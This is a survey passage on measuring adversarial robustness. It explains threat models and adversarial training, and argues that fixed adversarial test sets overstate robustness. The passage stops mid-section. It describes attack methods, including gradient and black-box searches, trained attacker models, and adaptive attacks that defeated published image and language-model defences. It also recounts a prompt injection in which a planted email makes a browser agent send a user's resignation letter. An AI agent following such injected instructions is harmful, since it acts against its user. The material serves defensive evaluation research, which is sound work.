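# Measuring adversarial robustness: fixed test sets and fresh attacks

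## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps working correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. The usual attack uses an adversarial example, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as an input designed to force a machine-learning system into an erroneous output. Ordinary accuracy can be measured on a sample of typical inputs. Robustness is harder to measure because it depends on the worst input an opponent can find. An opponent who searches for that input may find it quickly, but a random sample will rarely contain it. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

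In the best-known case, described in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed a faint pattern from an image classifier called GoogLeNet and added it to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3%, according to a caption in the radiology survey *Convolutional neural networks*, which reprints the images. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect to many small changes adding up. Each pixel changes by only about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, but every change pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer, and the combined effect across all the pixels is large.

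Attacks on language models are often placed in the material the models read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which a language model can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's automated attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

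This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, to divert it from its user's task. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, attribute the weakness to models taking in data and instructions through the same channel. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to break its own rules. Usage varies a little. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call the email case *indirect* prompt injection and use *direct* prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the instructions of the developer who deployed the model.

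### Threat models

Robustness is only meaningful relative to a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know, what they can change and what resources they can use. For example, an attacker allowed to replace the panda image with a photograph of a gibbon would get the label "gibbon", but the classifier would not have failed. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

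Threat models for images usually forbid changing any pixel by more than a small amount, ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that this rule is highly limited and a poor match for real threats. They defend it because it is exact, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. A model that withstands attacks under the rule may still fail under those conditions. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, so threat models for language-model agents tend to restrict where the attacker may write. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. GPT-Red may rewrite a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unprivileged files. It may not change the user's configuration files, and automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules. It also has a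 limited number of queries to its target. This limit is part of its attack budget, which is the queries, compute, time or human effort that an attacker may use.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has access to everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the model's responses. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for anything in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights. These labels are rough. For example, Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's access as black-box, but it often receives the probabilities the target assigned to each piece of text, and sometimes a full record of the target's run, which an ordinary user would not get.

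Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the weights are private. The advice comes from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a small, replaceable key. An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works.

### How an attack finds a failing input

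Small changes to an image produce small changes in a classifier's probabilities, so an attacker who has the weights can use gradients to find the direction of change that raises the probability of a wrong answer fastest. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of an airplane picture that the attacker alters slightly in the direction that makes "cat" more probable. Goodfellow and colleagues' method takes one such step and changes every pixel by the full permitted amount. When they allowed changes of up to a quarter of the brightness range on handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

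In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) take many smaller steps instead. They recompute the gradient after each step and move the image back inside the permitted range if it has left it. This search can stop at a point that is only locally the worst, so they also restarted it from random positions. They ran 100,000 restarts for each of five images, and the searches ended at points that were all about equally bad for the model. They took this as evidence that no other method relying only on gradients would find much worse points, though they allowed that isolated exceptions might exist.

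An attacker without access to the model's weights can still work by trial and error, altering the input, querying the model and keeping the alterations that help. This is easier if the model reports its confidence, because each query then shows whether the last change helped, but it remains practical when the model returns only a label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model to imitate the target's answers, use the substitute's gradients to craft inputs, and try those inputs on the target. This often works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others.

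A third approach is to train a model to do the attacking. OpenAI trained the attacker for Atlas by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a reward when one succeeds and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Before committing to an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, get back a trace of the target agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft. GPT-Red works similarly. Wallace and colleagues found that, with the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its drafts in sequence succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

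### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which shows the model attacks during training. Each round consists of attacking the current version of the model, then training it to give the correct answer on the inputs that the attack produced. New attacks are needed each round because an input that fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new adversarial examples throughout training and gave attacked and unattacked images equal weight. The network's error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

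Mądry and colleagues wrote the procedure as a single objective. In slightly simplified notation it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \max_{z\in A(x)}\; \ell(\theta, z, y)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over all such pairs in the data. A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the threat model permits, and z is one of them. The loss, ℓ, grows as the model's output on z gets further from y. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted version of x with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average of these losses low.

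If training could push this quantity to nearly zero, the model would resist every permitted change on practically all data, whatever attack was used. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack algorithm finds the most damaging z it can, and training lowers the loss on that z. The algorithm or attacker model that supplies z is called the training-time attacker. A low training loss implies robustness only to the extent that the training-time attacker comes close to the true worst case.

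Adversarial training for language models follows the same loop, though no formula defines which changes the attacker may make. When OpenAI's attacker finds a new class of injection against Atlas, the company trains an updated agent on it and ships that agent to users. OpenAI trained another attacker, GPT-Red, at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. If resisting the attack had been enough, a defender could have scored perfectly by doing nothing. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training its production model GPT-5.6.

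Vassilev and colleagues report that generating attacks throughout adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and that the training usually lowers a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on digits, however, error on unattacked images fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Because of that trade-off, evaluators report more than one number for the defended model, the model whose robustness they are measuring. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model handles correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that it still handles correctly under a stated attack, so inputs that the model gets wrong even without an attack also lower its robust accuracy.

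Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, had a robust accuracy of 46% against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against weaker attacks that worked without access to the network. Each figure is also an upper limit, since a better search might find changes that fool the network on some of the images it classified correctly.

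Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted targets on which the attack works. Reports of ASR need to state the denominator because, as Carlini and colleagues note, papers differ over whether an adversarial example must come from an input that the model classified correctly before the attack. The rate also depends on how a paper counts repeated attempts. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds, so the rate cannot fall as the number of attempts grows. Elsewhere in the same paper they average over attempts, which can give a much lower figure for the same model.

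### Training on some attacks and testing on the rest

Searching for new attacks on every model takes effort, so many developers use a shortcut from ordinary machine learning. They generate a large collection of attacks, train the model on most of it and test the model on the rest. The held-out part is a fixed adversarial test set, a stored collection of adversarial examples that anyone can replay unchanged against any model. It is easy to run, and two laboratories that use the same set can compare their results.

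In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the researchers applied twelve published jailbreak methods to 808 harmful requests, which gave 9,696 attack prompts, and assigned half to training and half to testing. They made the test stricter than the basic procedure requires by using only five of the twelve methods in training, so more than half of the test prompts came from methods not used in training. *TRACER* (2026) evaluates a defence against indirect prompt injection. Its training and test sets contain different school mathematics problems, and the test attacks use new templates and paraphrases, but the families of attack are deliberately the same. The paper acknowledges that its main result therefore applies to known or family-matched attacks and does not extend to arbitrary ones.

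Wallace and colleagues made the split harder still by ranking a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and testing it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each domain and all of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with elevated access to tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks on each of these held-out sets, and 89% on the best of them. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red composed new attacks while querying GPT-5.6, and its success rate stayed below 4%. That exercise goes beyond a stored test set, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI had trained GPT-Red only against models up to GPT-5.5.

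Adversarial training relies on an assumption that *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) states explicitly, that training on a sufficiently diverse set of attacks will protect a model against attacks it has not seen. The corresponding assumption is often reasonable for ordinary data, because next month's photographs will mostly resemble last month's. An attacker, however, can search for a kind of input that the training attacks did not cover and on which the model fails.

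*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an image classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained against one-step gradient attacks. The classifier misclassified 26.6% of images when the attack was computed from its own gradients, and 36.3% when the attack was computed on a different, undefended network and the images were transferred. The attack was therefore more effective when computed without access to the defended model. This early result raises doubt about how well a score on held-out attacks predicts robustness against an attacker who starts work only after training is over.

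## Why a fixed adversarial test set gives too high a figure

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no allowed attack works. Evaluators can rarely measure it, because a threat model usually permits far more altered inputs than anyone could check. Instead, they measure the share of inputs that survive a particular attack. On the same inputs, that share cannot be lower than the true robust accuracy, and it may be much higher.

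### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

As before, θ is the model's weights and A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the threat model permits, which includes x itself. If h(z) is the model's answer on z, true robust accuracy is:

$$R(\theta)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,h_\theta(z)=y\ \text{ for every } z\in A(x)\,\big]$$

An attack, a, picks one permitted version of each input, a(x). The robust accuracy measured with that attack is:

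$$\hat R_a(\theta)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,h_\theta(a(x))=y\,\big]\;\ge\;R(\theta)$$

If the model is right on every permitted version of x, it is also right on the version the attack picked, so every truly robust input counts towards the measured figure. Any input on which this attack failed but another would have succeeded also counts, which makes the figure too high. This assumes that whenever an attack is counted as successful, the altered input lies within the threat model and the model's answer is wrong.

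An evaluator can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail. *MixAT* (2025), which trains language models to resist jailbreaks, tested one model with seven methods, including directly asking for the harmful content. The most effective method worked on 40% of requests, so testing with it alone would give a robustness figure of 60%. At least one of the seven worked on 55% of requests, which lowers the figure to 45%, and further attacks might lower it more.

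Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between a model's true and measured risk its "obscurity" to the attack. A model can score well because it has few adversarial examples or because it has many that the attack fails to find, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that a defender must show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. Later attacks have succeeded against many published defences, including all twelve examined in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

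### How this differs from ordinary testing

If the test photographs come from the same source as those the model will be used on, ordinary test accuracy is right on average, and a larger test set brings it closer to the true value. Uesato and colleagues point out that the loss under an attack, by contrast, is biased below the true adversarial risk. Testing on more inputs reduces the random error but not this bias.

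Ordinary inputs do not change in response to the model. People do not take a photograph differently because a certain classifier will label it, but an attacker chooses inputs because the model fails on them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) makes the same point about jailbreaks. A prompt in a fixed set stays the same however the defence responds, but an attacker can read the response and learn where the defence fails. For this reason, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, say that evaluating a defence means reasoning about all possible attackers, while many other areas of machine learning need only a held-out test set.

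Holding back some of the attacks at random does not solve the problem, because the training and test attacks still come from the same attacker, use the same methods in the same proportions, and target the same earlier versions of the model. A good score on the held-out attacks shows that the model has generalised beyond the attacks it was trained on, but only to more attacks of the same sort. The score does not measure robustness to attacks that the training-time attacker would never produce.

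A fixed test set can give too high a score for three reasons. Its examples may be stale, meaning that someone built them against a different model. Its coverage may be narrow, with too few kinds of attack. The search for attacks may have been weak, meaning that whoever built them did not optimise them enough, so better attacks of the same kind exist. A single test set can have all three problems.

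### Stale examples

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, isolated the effect of stale examples. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until the classification changes. Accuracy on 488 reviews fell from 97.34% to 3.48%, and they stored the altered reviews as a fixed test set. They then trained BERT again, changing only the random seed.

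The new copy scored 76.64% on the stored set, but only 1.64% when Si and colleagues ran TextFooler again, this time against the new copy. Nobody had made the copy more robust, yet on the stored set it appeared more than twenty times as accurate as the original. A second copy gave nearly the same result. With PWWS, another synonym attack, accuracy was 69.88% on the stored set and 25.61% under a new attack, a smaller but still large gap.

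Si and colleagues call testing on a fixed set "static attack evaluation" and testing with a fresh attack "targeted attack evaluation". Researchers did not always report which method they had used, so Si and colleagues had to email some of them to find out. Models that Si and colleagues trained on adversarial examples did well on the fixed set but poorly under a fresh attack. Under a fresh TextFooler attack on the film reviews, this training raised BERT's accuracy only from 1.64% to 3.07%.

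Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar gap with images. They attacked a CIFAR10 classifier, added 50,000 of the attacked images to its training data, retrained it and tested it on attacked images they held back. Then they ran the attack again on the retrained classifier. They did this separately for four attacks. Two of them, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, use the classifier's gradients to search for the smallest change that makes it misclassify an image. The third is Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step gradient attack. In the fourth, a neural network generates a single pattern that can be added to any image.

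| Attack | Images fooled before retraining | Accuracy on held-out attacked images | Images fooled when the attack ran again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 90.8% | 99% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 90.1% | 99% |
| One-step gradient | 92.8% | 90.2% | 44.7% |
| Single generated pattern | 82% | 91.1% | 13% |

The held-out scores are almost identical, at 90% to 91%, but the share of images fooled by a new attack ranges from 13% to 99%. The held-out scores therefore did not show which attacks the retraining had stopped. The two 99% figures are for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which have no fixed limit on how much they change an image. Even a fairly robust network may eventually be fooled by them, so the size of the change needed would be a better measure of its robustness.

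Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining is an easy defence in practice, because real attackers seldom have continuous access to a network's gradients. Their evidence is limited, since the generated pattern was the only attack they classed as black-box. Tramèr and colleagues had also already shown that images computed on an undefended network could fool an adversarially trained one.

An attack can also be out of date because the defender has since added a component. Uesato and colleagues examined a defence that uses a neural network to clean each image before a classifier labels it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the defended classifier was 75% accurate on images built to fool the classifier without the cleaning step. When they built the attack against the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%.

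Results for commercial language models can go out of date between releases. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested jailbreaks that consist of a single persuasive prompt, which succeeded 0.42% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5 and 7.63% against the point release that followed.

### Narrow coverage

Even when the examples are recent, a stored set reproduces the mix of attacks that its maker happened to use. Suppose an attacker uses strategy k for a share pₖ of its attempts, and that strategy works on a share sₖ of its targets. The overall attack success rate is then:

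$$\text{ASR}=\sum_k p_k\,s_k$$

The success rate of each kind of attack, sₖ, depends on the model, but the attacker chooses what share of its attempts, pₖ, to spend on each kind. A fixed test set keeps the training-time attacker's shares, while a new attacker can put all of its attempts into the kind that works best.

A hypothetical model has a clean accuracy of 90%. The attacker used in its training mostly used strategy A, which can happen when training rewards an attacker for what already works. It used B less often, C occasionally and D never. After adversarial training, the model resists A and B well, but its training included too few C attacks for it to learn to resist them, and no D attacks.

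| Strategy | Share of the held-out set | Success rate on the trained model | Contribution to ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 5% | 3.5 points |
| B | 28% | 5% | 1.4 points |
| C | 2% | 100% | 2.0 points |
| D | 0% | 90% | 0 points |

The held-out attack success rate (ASR) is 3.5 + 1.4 + 2.0 = 6.9%. ASR is measured over the inputs that the model classifies correctly without an attack, which are 90% of the total, so robust accuracy is 90% × (1 − 0.069) = 83.8%. Against the same model, an attacker that uses only D has an ASR of 90%, which leaves a robust accuracy of 90% × 0.10 = 9%.

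A larger test set would not reveal the problem. With 1,000 held-out attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the ASR runs from about 5.3% to 8.5%, and with 100,000 it would be narrower. The interval covers only the random error in sampling from the training-time attacker's mix, so it does not rule out an ASR of 90% on other attacks.

Strategy C works every time, so an attacker that used only C would reduce robust accuracy to zero, which is therefore the model's true robust accuracy. The overall average hides this because C makes up only 2% of the held-out set, but an evaluator who listed results by strategy would see it. The set contains no examples of strategy D, so no breakdown of the results could reveal it, and an evaluator would have to search for it separately.

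Averages have concealed failures like C in practice. The image-cleaning defence that Uesato and colleagues broke had won a 2017 competition in which participants submitted attacks and defences separately. According to Tramèr and colleagues, it averaged 95.3% accuracy across all the submitted attacks but was only 11.8% accurate against some of them.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adversarial training against prompt injection remained brittle when the generated examples covered too few strategies. The paper tested stored attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, tested adaptive attacks on only 40 cases that it had identified as vulnerable. Some of the difference between the stored and adaptive results may therefore come from the choice of cases.

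Many attempts with one kind of attack do not show how well a model resists other kinds. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, campaigns of 50,000 attempts with stored attacks that disguise a harmful request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. TAP, an automated search that revises its prompts, succeeded 5.02% of the time against Fable 5 and 8.75% against Fable 5.1. TAP also uses different methods from the stored attacks, so these figures do not show how much of the difference comes from adapting.

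### Weak search

Even an attack of the right kind, aimed at the right model, can fail because its search stopped too early or in the wrong place. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how much one strong attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack, missed. It used a network small enough for verification software to find the closest adversarial example to an image and prove that none was closer. In the runs that finished, under the usual limit on the change to any pixel, the closest example was on average about 12% nearer to the original image than the one the attack found. In many cases it was 30% or 40% nearer.

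If the permitted change falls between these two distances, the attack fails and the image is wrongly counted as robust. The gap, a modest 12% or so, arose because gradient descent had settled at a local optimum, and starting from random points nearby did not help much. The same software proved that adversarial training had increased the change needed to fool this network by a factor of 4.2.

Uesato and colleagues also attacked a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, first with a gradient attack and then with a search that doesn't use gradients. The second attack succeeded on only 0.2% of the images where the first had failed. This makes it less likely that the network seemed robust only because gradient attacks missed its weaknesses, though both attacks could have missed the same examples.

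An attack may also maximise the wrong quantity. The attacker wants a wrong answer, but correctness is all-or-nothing and gives a gradient search no direction to follow. Most attacks therefore maximise a smoother quantity such as the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls. If an attack on a ten-way classifier lowers that probability to 20% and spreads the rest evenly over the nine wrong labels, the loss is about 1.61, but each wrong label has only about 9%, so the classifier is still correct. If the attack instead left 45% on the correct label and put 55% on one wrong label, the loss would be only 0.80, but the classifier would be wrong. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found real examples of this pattern among failed attacks on an adversarially trained network.

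Xia and colleagues divide the evaluation error into three terms, which differ from the categories used here. One covers the use of a substitute loss, and another covers the failure of the search to reach the maximum. Both are forms of weak search. The remaining term covers changes that look harmless to a person but fall outside the evaluator's mathematical limit. This resembles narrow coverage, although a test set can also miss kinds of attack that its threat model permits. They have no term for stale examples, because their formula assumes that the attack runs on the model under test.

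### Collapse after one-step adversarial training

A weak attack inflates the robustness figure most when it is used for both training and testing. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack relies on the loss being nearly linear, so that the gradient at the original image gives a good direction across the whole permitted range. Training against this attack can lower the loss in two ways. The network can become robust, or it can learn a loss surface that bends sharply around each image, so that the gradient there gives a poor direction. In the second case, the one-step attack fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

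Tramèr and colleagues tested the ImageNet classifier that had done worse against transferred images than against its own one-step attack. They moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, to escape the sharply curved region, and the classifier's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Attacks computed on this classifier were also less effective against undefended networks. These results suggest that training had made the attack produce weaker examples rather than teaching the classifier to resist strong ones.

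Including the random step in training did not solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier on this improved attack. The classifier was more than 90% accurate against that attack, but 18.0% accurate against a 20-step attack within the same limits.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the sudden form of this failure "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under a multi-step attack can drop to zero during training, even on the training images. They trained several CIFAR10 classifiers with one-step attacks and tested each with a 50-step attack restarted from ten random points.

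| One-step attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Starts at a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training against a weak attack does not always produce a weak model. With a random start and a suitable step size, one-step training came close to the 50.69% accuracy under attack that Wong and colleagues obtained by training on a seven-step attack. But clean accuracy barely differs between classifiers whose robustness collapsed and those whose robustness did not, so an evaluator needs a stronger attack to tell them apart. Wong and colleagues suggest that attacks during training need to span the whole range of permitted changes, rather than always moving pixels to the edge of that range.

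The problem has persisted. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that a network trained from scratch with one-step attacks again ended with almost no accuracy under a multi-step attack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the same one-step training collapsed on one of three random seeds. On the other two, the network reached 49.34% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2024) omits the one-step scores of collapsed models because they give a false sense of security. The cause is still under study. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes that the network overfits to the attack pattern much as a model with a backdoor responds to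 its trigger.

### Exploitability and the best response

Game theory has a measure of weakness that does not depend on a fixed collection of opponents. A best response to a player's strategy is the counter-strategy that does best against it. The player's exploitability is how much more an opponent can gain from a best response than they would get if both sides played perfectly. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the exploitability of player 1's strategy, σ₁, as:

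$$\epsilon_1(\sigma_1)=b_2(\sigma_1)-v_2^*$$

Here b₂(σ₁) is the highest average payoff player 2 can get against σ₁, and v₂* is player 2's payoff when both sides play perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, v₂* is zero. Suppose player 1 chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Player 2's best response is always to choose paper, which wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. An opponent who plays perfectly, choosing all three equally often, only breaks even and would never discover the weakness.

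Finding an exact best response is impractical in large games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) instead freezes one player and trains another to beat it. The trained opponent may miss a better counter-strategy, so its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound for the same reason, since the attacks used may miss others that would succeed.

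In a test on Leduc poker, a game small enough for a computer to calculate the exact best response, a nearly perfect general player won only 30% of what it could have won from one weak agent. An opponent trained specifically against that agent won 93% of the maximum. Researchers have since used trained opponents elsewhere. For example, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) measures how exploitable a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker is by training new agents against frozen copies of it.

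A fixed adversarial test set is like a collection of games against past opponents, while true robust accuracy depends on the best response to the present model. In the four-strategy example, a best response uses C every time and always succeeds. Worst-case measures have a limit, however. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns, so they suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it can win.

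### When stored attacks are informative

One objection is that attacks often transfer between models, so a stored set may reveal weaknesses in models its makers never saw. Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues provide good evidence for this. Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network, misclassified 22.0% of ordinary images, 43.8% of images attacked using a different network, and 69.6% of images attacked using its own gradients. The transferred images caused a little under half as many extra errors as the direct attack.

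However, transfer varies a great deal. When Si and colleagues repeated their experiment with SST-2, another collection of film reviews, the stored TextFooler examples reduced a new copy's accuracy from 91.10% to 45.36%. On the first collection, the stored examples reduced accuracy only to 76.64%. New attacks reduced it to below 4% on both collections. An evaluator who had only the stored results could not have known how much further new attacks would reduce accuracy.

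Resistance can also transfer to new attacks, but how much depends on how the developer trained the model. *MixAT* reports that its models resisted two kinds of jailbreak not used in their training. In a control experiment, models trained on stored attacks were much less robust than models whose attacks were regenerated during training.

A fixed set is most informative when the model does badly on it. If a stored attack works, the model has a weakness, even if the attack was built for a different model. Rerunning old attacks is therefore an easy check after every update, since a single success shows that the model is vulnerable without further testing.

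A good score on a fixed set is informative when the expected attackers resemble those who produced the set. Many real attackers cannot query the model at length and reuse published attacks. For attackers who transfer images without querying the model, Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, robustness to the attacks used in training limits the error from a future attack. One assumption is that the future attack is not much stronger on average than the training attacks, and an evaluator cannot check this with a stored set. Uesato and colleagues add that attacks built on a substitute model may not transfer if the substitute shares only some components with the target, so such a failure is weak evidence of robustness.

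Stored sets are less reliable than fresh attacks for ranking models, even though every model gets the same questions, because those questions are hardest for the model that the attacks were built to defeat. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the two new copies of BERT scored far higher than the original on the stored film reviews, but slightly lower under new attacks.

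## How far reported robustness fell when defences were attacked again

Most of what researchers know about the size of this error comes from re-evaluations, in which they build new attacks against a published defence and compare the result with the published figure. The early re-evaluations covered image classifiers, and since 2025 they have mainly covered language models.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

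In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost nobody was testing defences with adaptive attacks at the time. The share of defences tested this way rose to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020.

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, except two with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. They deprived the attacker of a useful gradient, for instance by adding a processing step that has none or by changing the input at random, but adversarial examples still existed. The researchers replaced the steps that had no useful gradient with smooth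 approximations and averaged the gradient over the randomness. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

The table lists six of the nine defences. Their evaluations used different datasets and different limits on how much an image could be changed, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Accuracy under its developers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
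|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations that remove or rebuild detail | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves each image towards more typical ones) | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |
| Mądry and colleagues' multi-step adversarial training | 46% | 47% |

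Both defences whose reported robustness held up used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy under attack for their network, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. The network still failed on more than half of the images, but the reported figure was accurate. The attack used in training was already about as strong as any that Athalye and colleagues could mount within the same threat model.

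Adding another defence to adversarial training could reduce robustness. The developers of thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Under the new attack, the combination scored 30%, well below adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to training with an attack too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

By 2020, defence developers had largely accepted that they should try adaptive attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues examined whether their attempts were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, and reported all thirteen whatever the outcome. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence, in most cases to the level of a baseline model without the defence. When the team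 offered their code and examples to the developers, one group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

The new attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Some developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for a successful attack. No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks.

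### Twelve defences for language models

Language-model researchers did not adopt these habits. Many tested their defences on stored collections of jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general-purpose attack with a small budget. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 2025 Zhan and colleagues bypassed each of eight published defences against indirect prompt injection more than half of the time. In October of that year *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Milad Nasr and thirteen colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, extended the test to twelve defences, including some against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported an ASR near zero for most of the twelve.

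The defences work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for instance with special delimiters, so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a defensive prompt that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta SecAlign train models to resist prompt injection.
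- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that look for attacks.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

Nasr's team used four kinds of attacker, each of which repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and revised the promising ones. The first followed gradients, and the team used it only against RPO. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to favour attacks that scored well, with five attempts per session and 32 sessions per test case. The third was a search in which one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and another graded them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

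The team tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks such as handling email and calendars, and the attacker plants text in the results of its tool calls. The table compares the ASR of AgentDojo's fixed attack template with that of the new search on 80 cases. Each column is a different underlying model, and each cell gives the template's ASR first.

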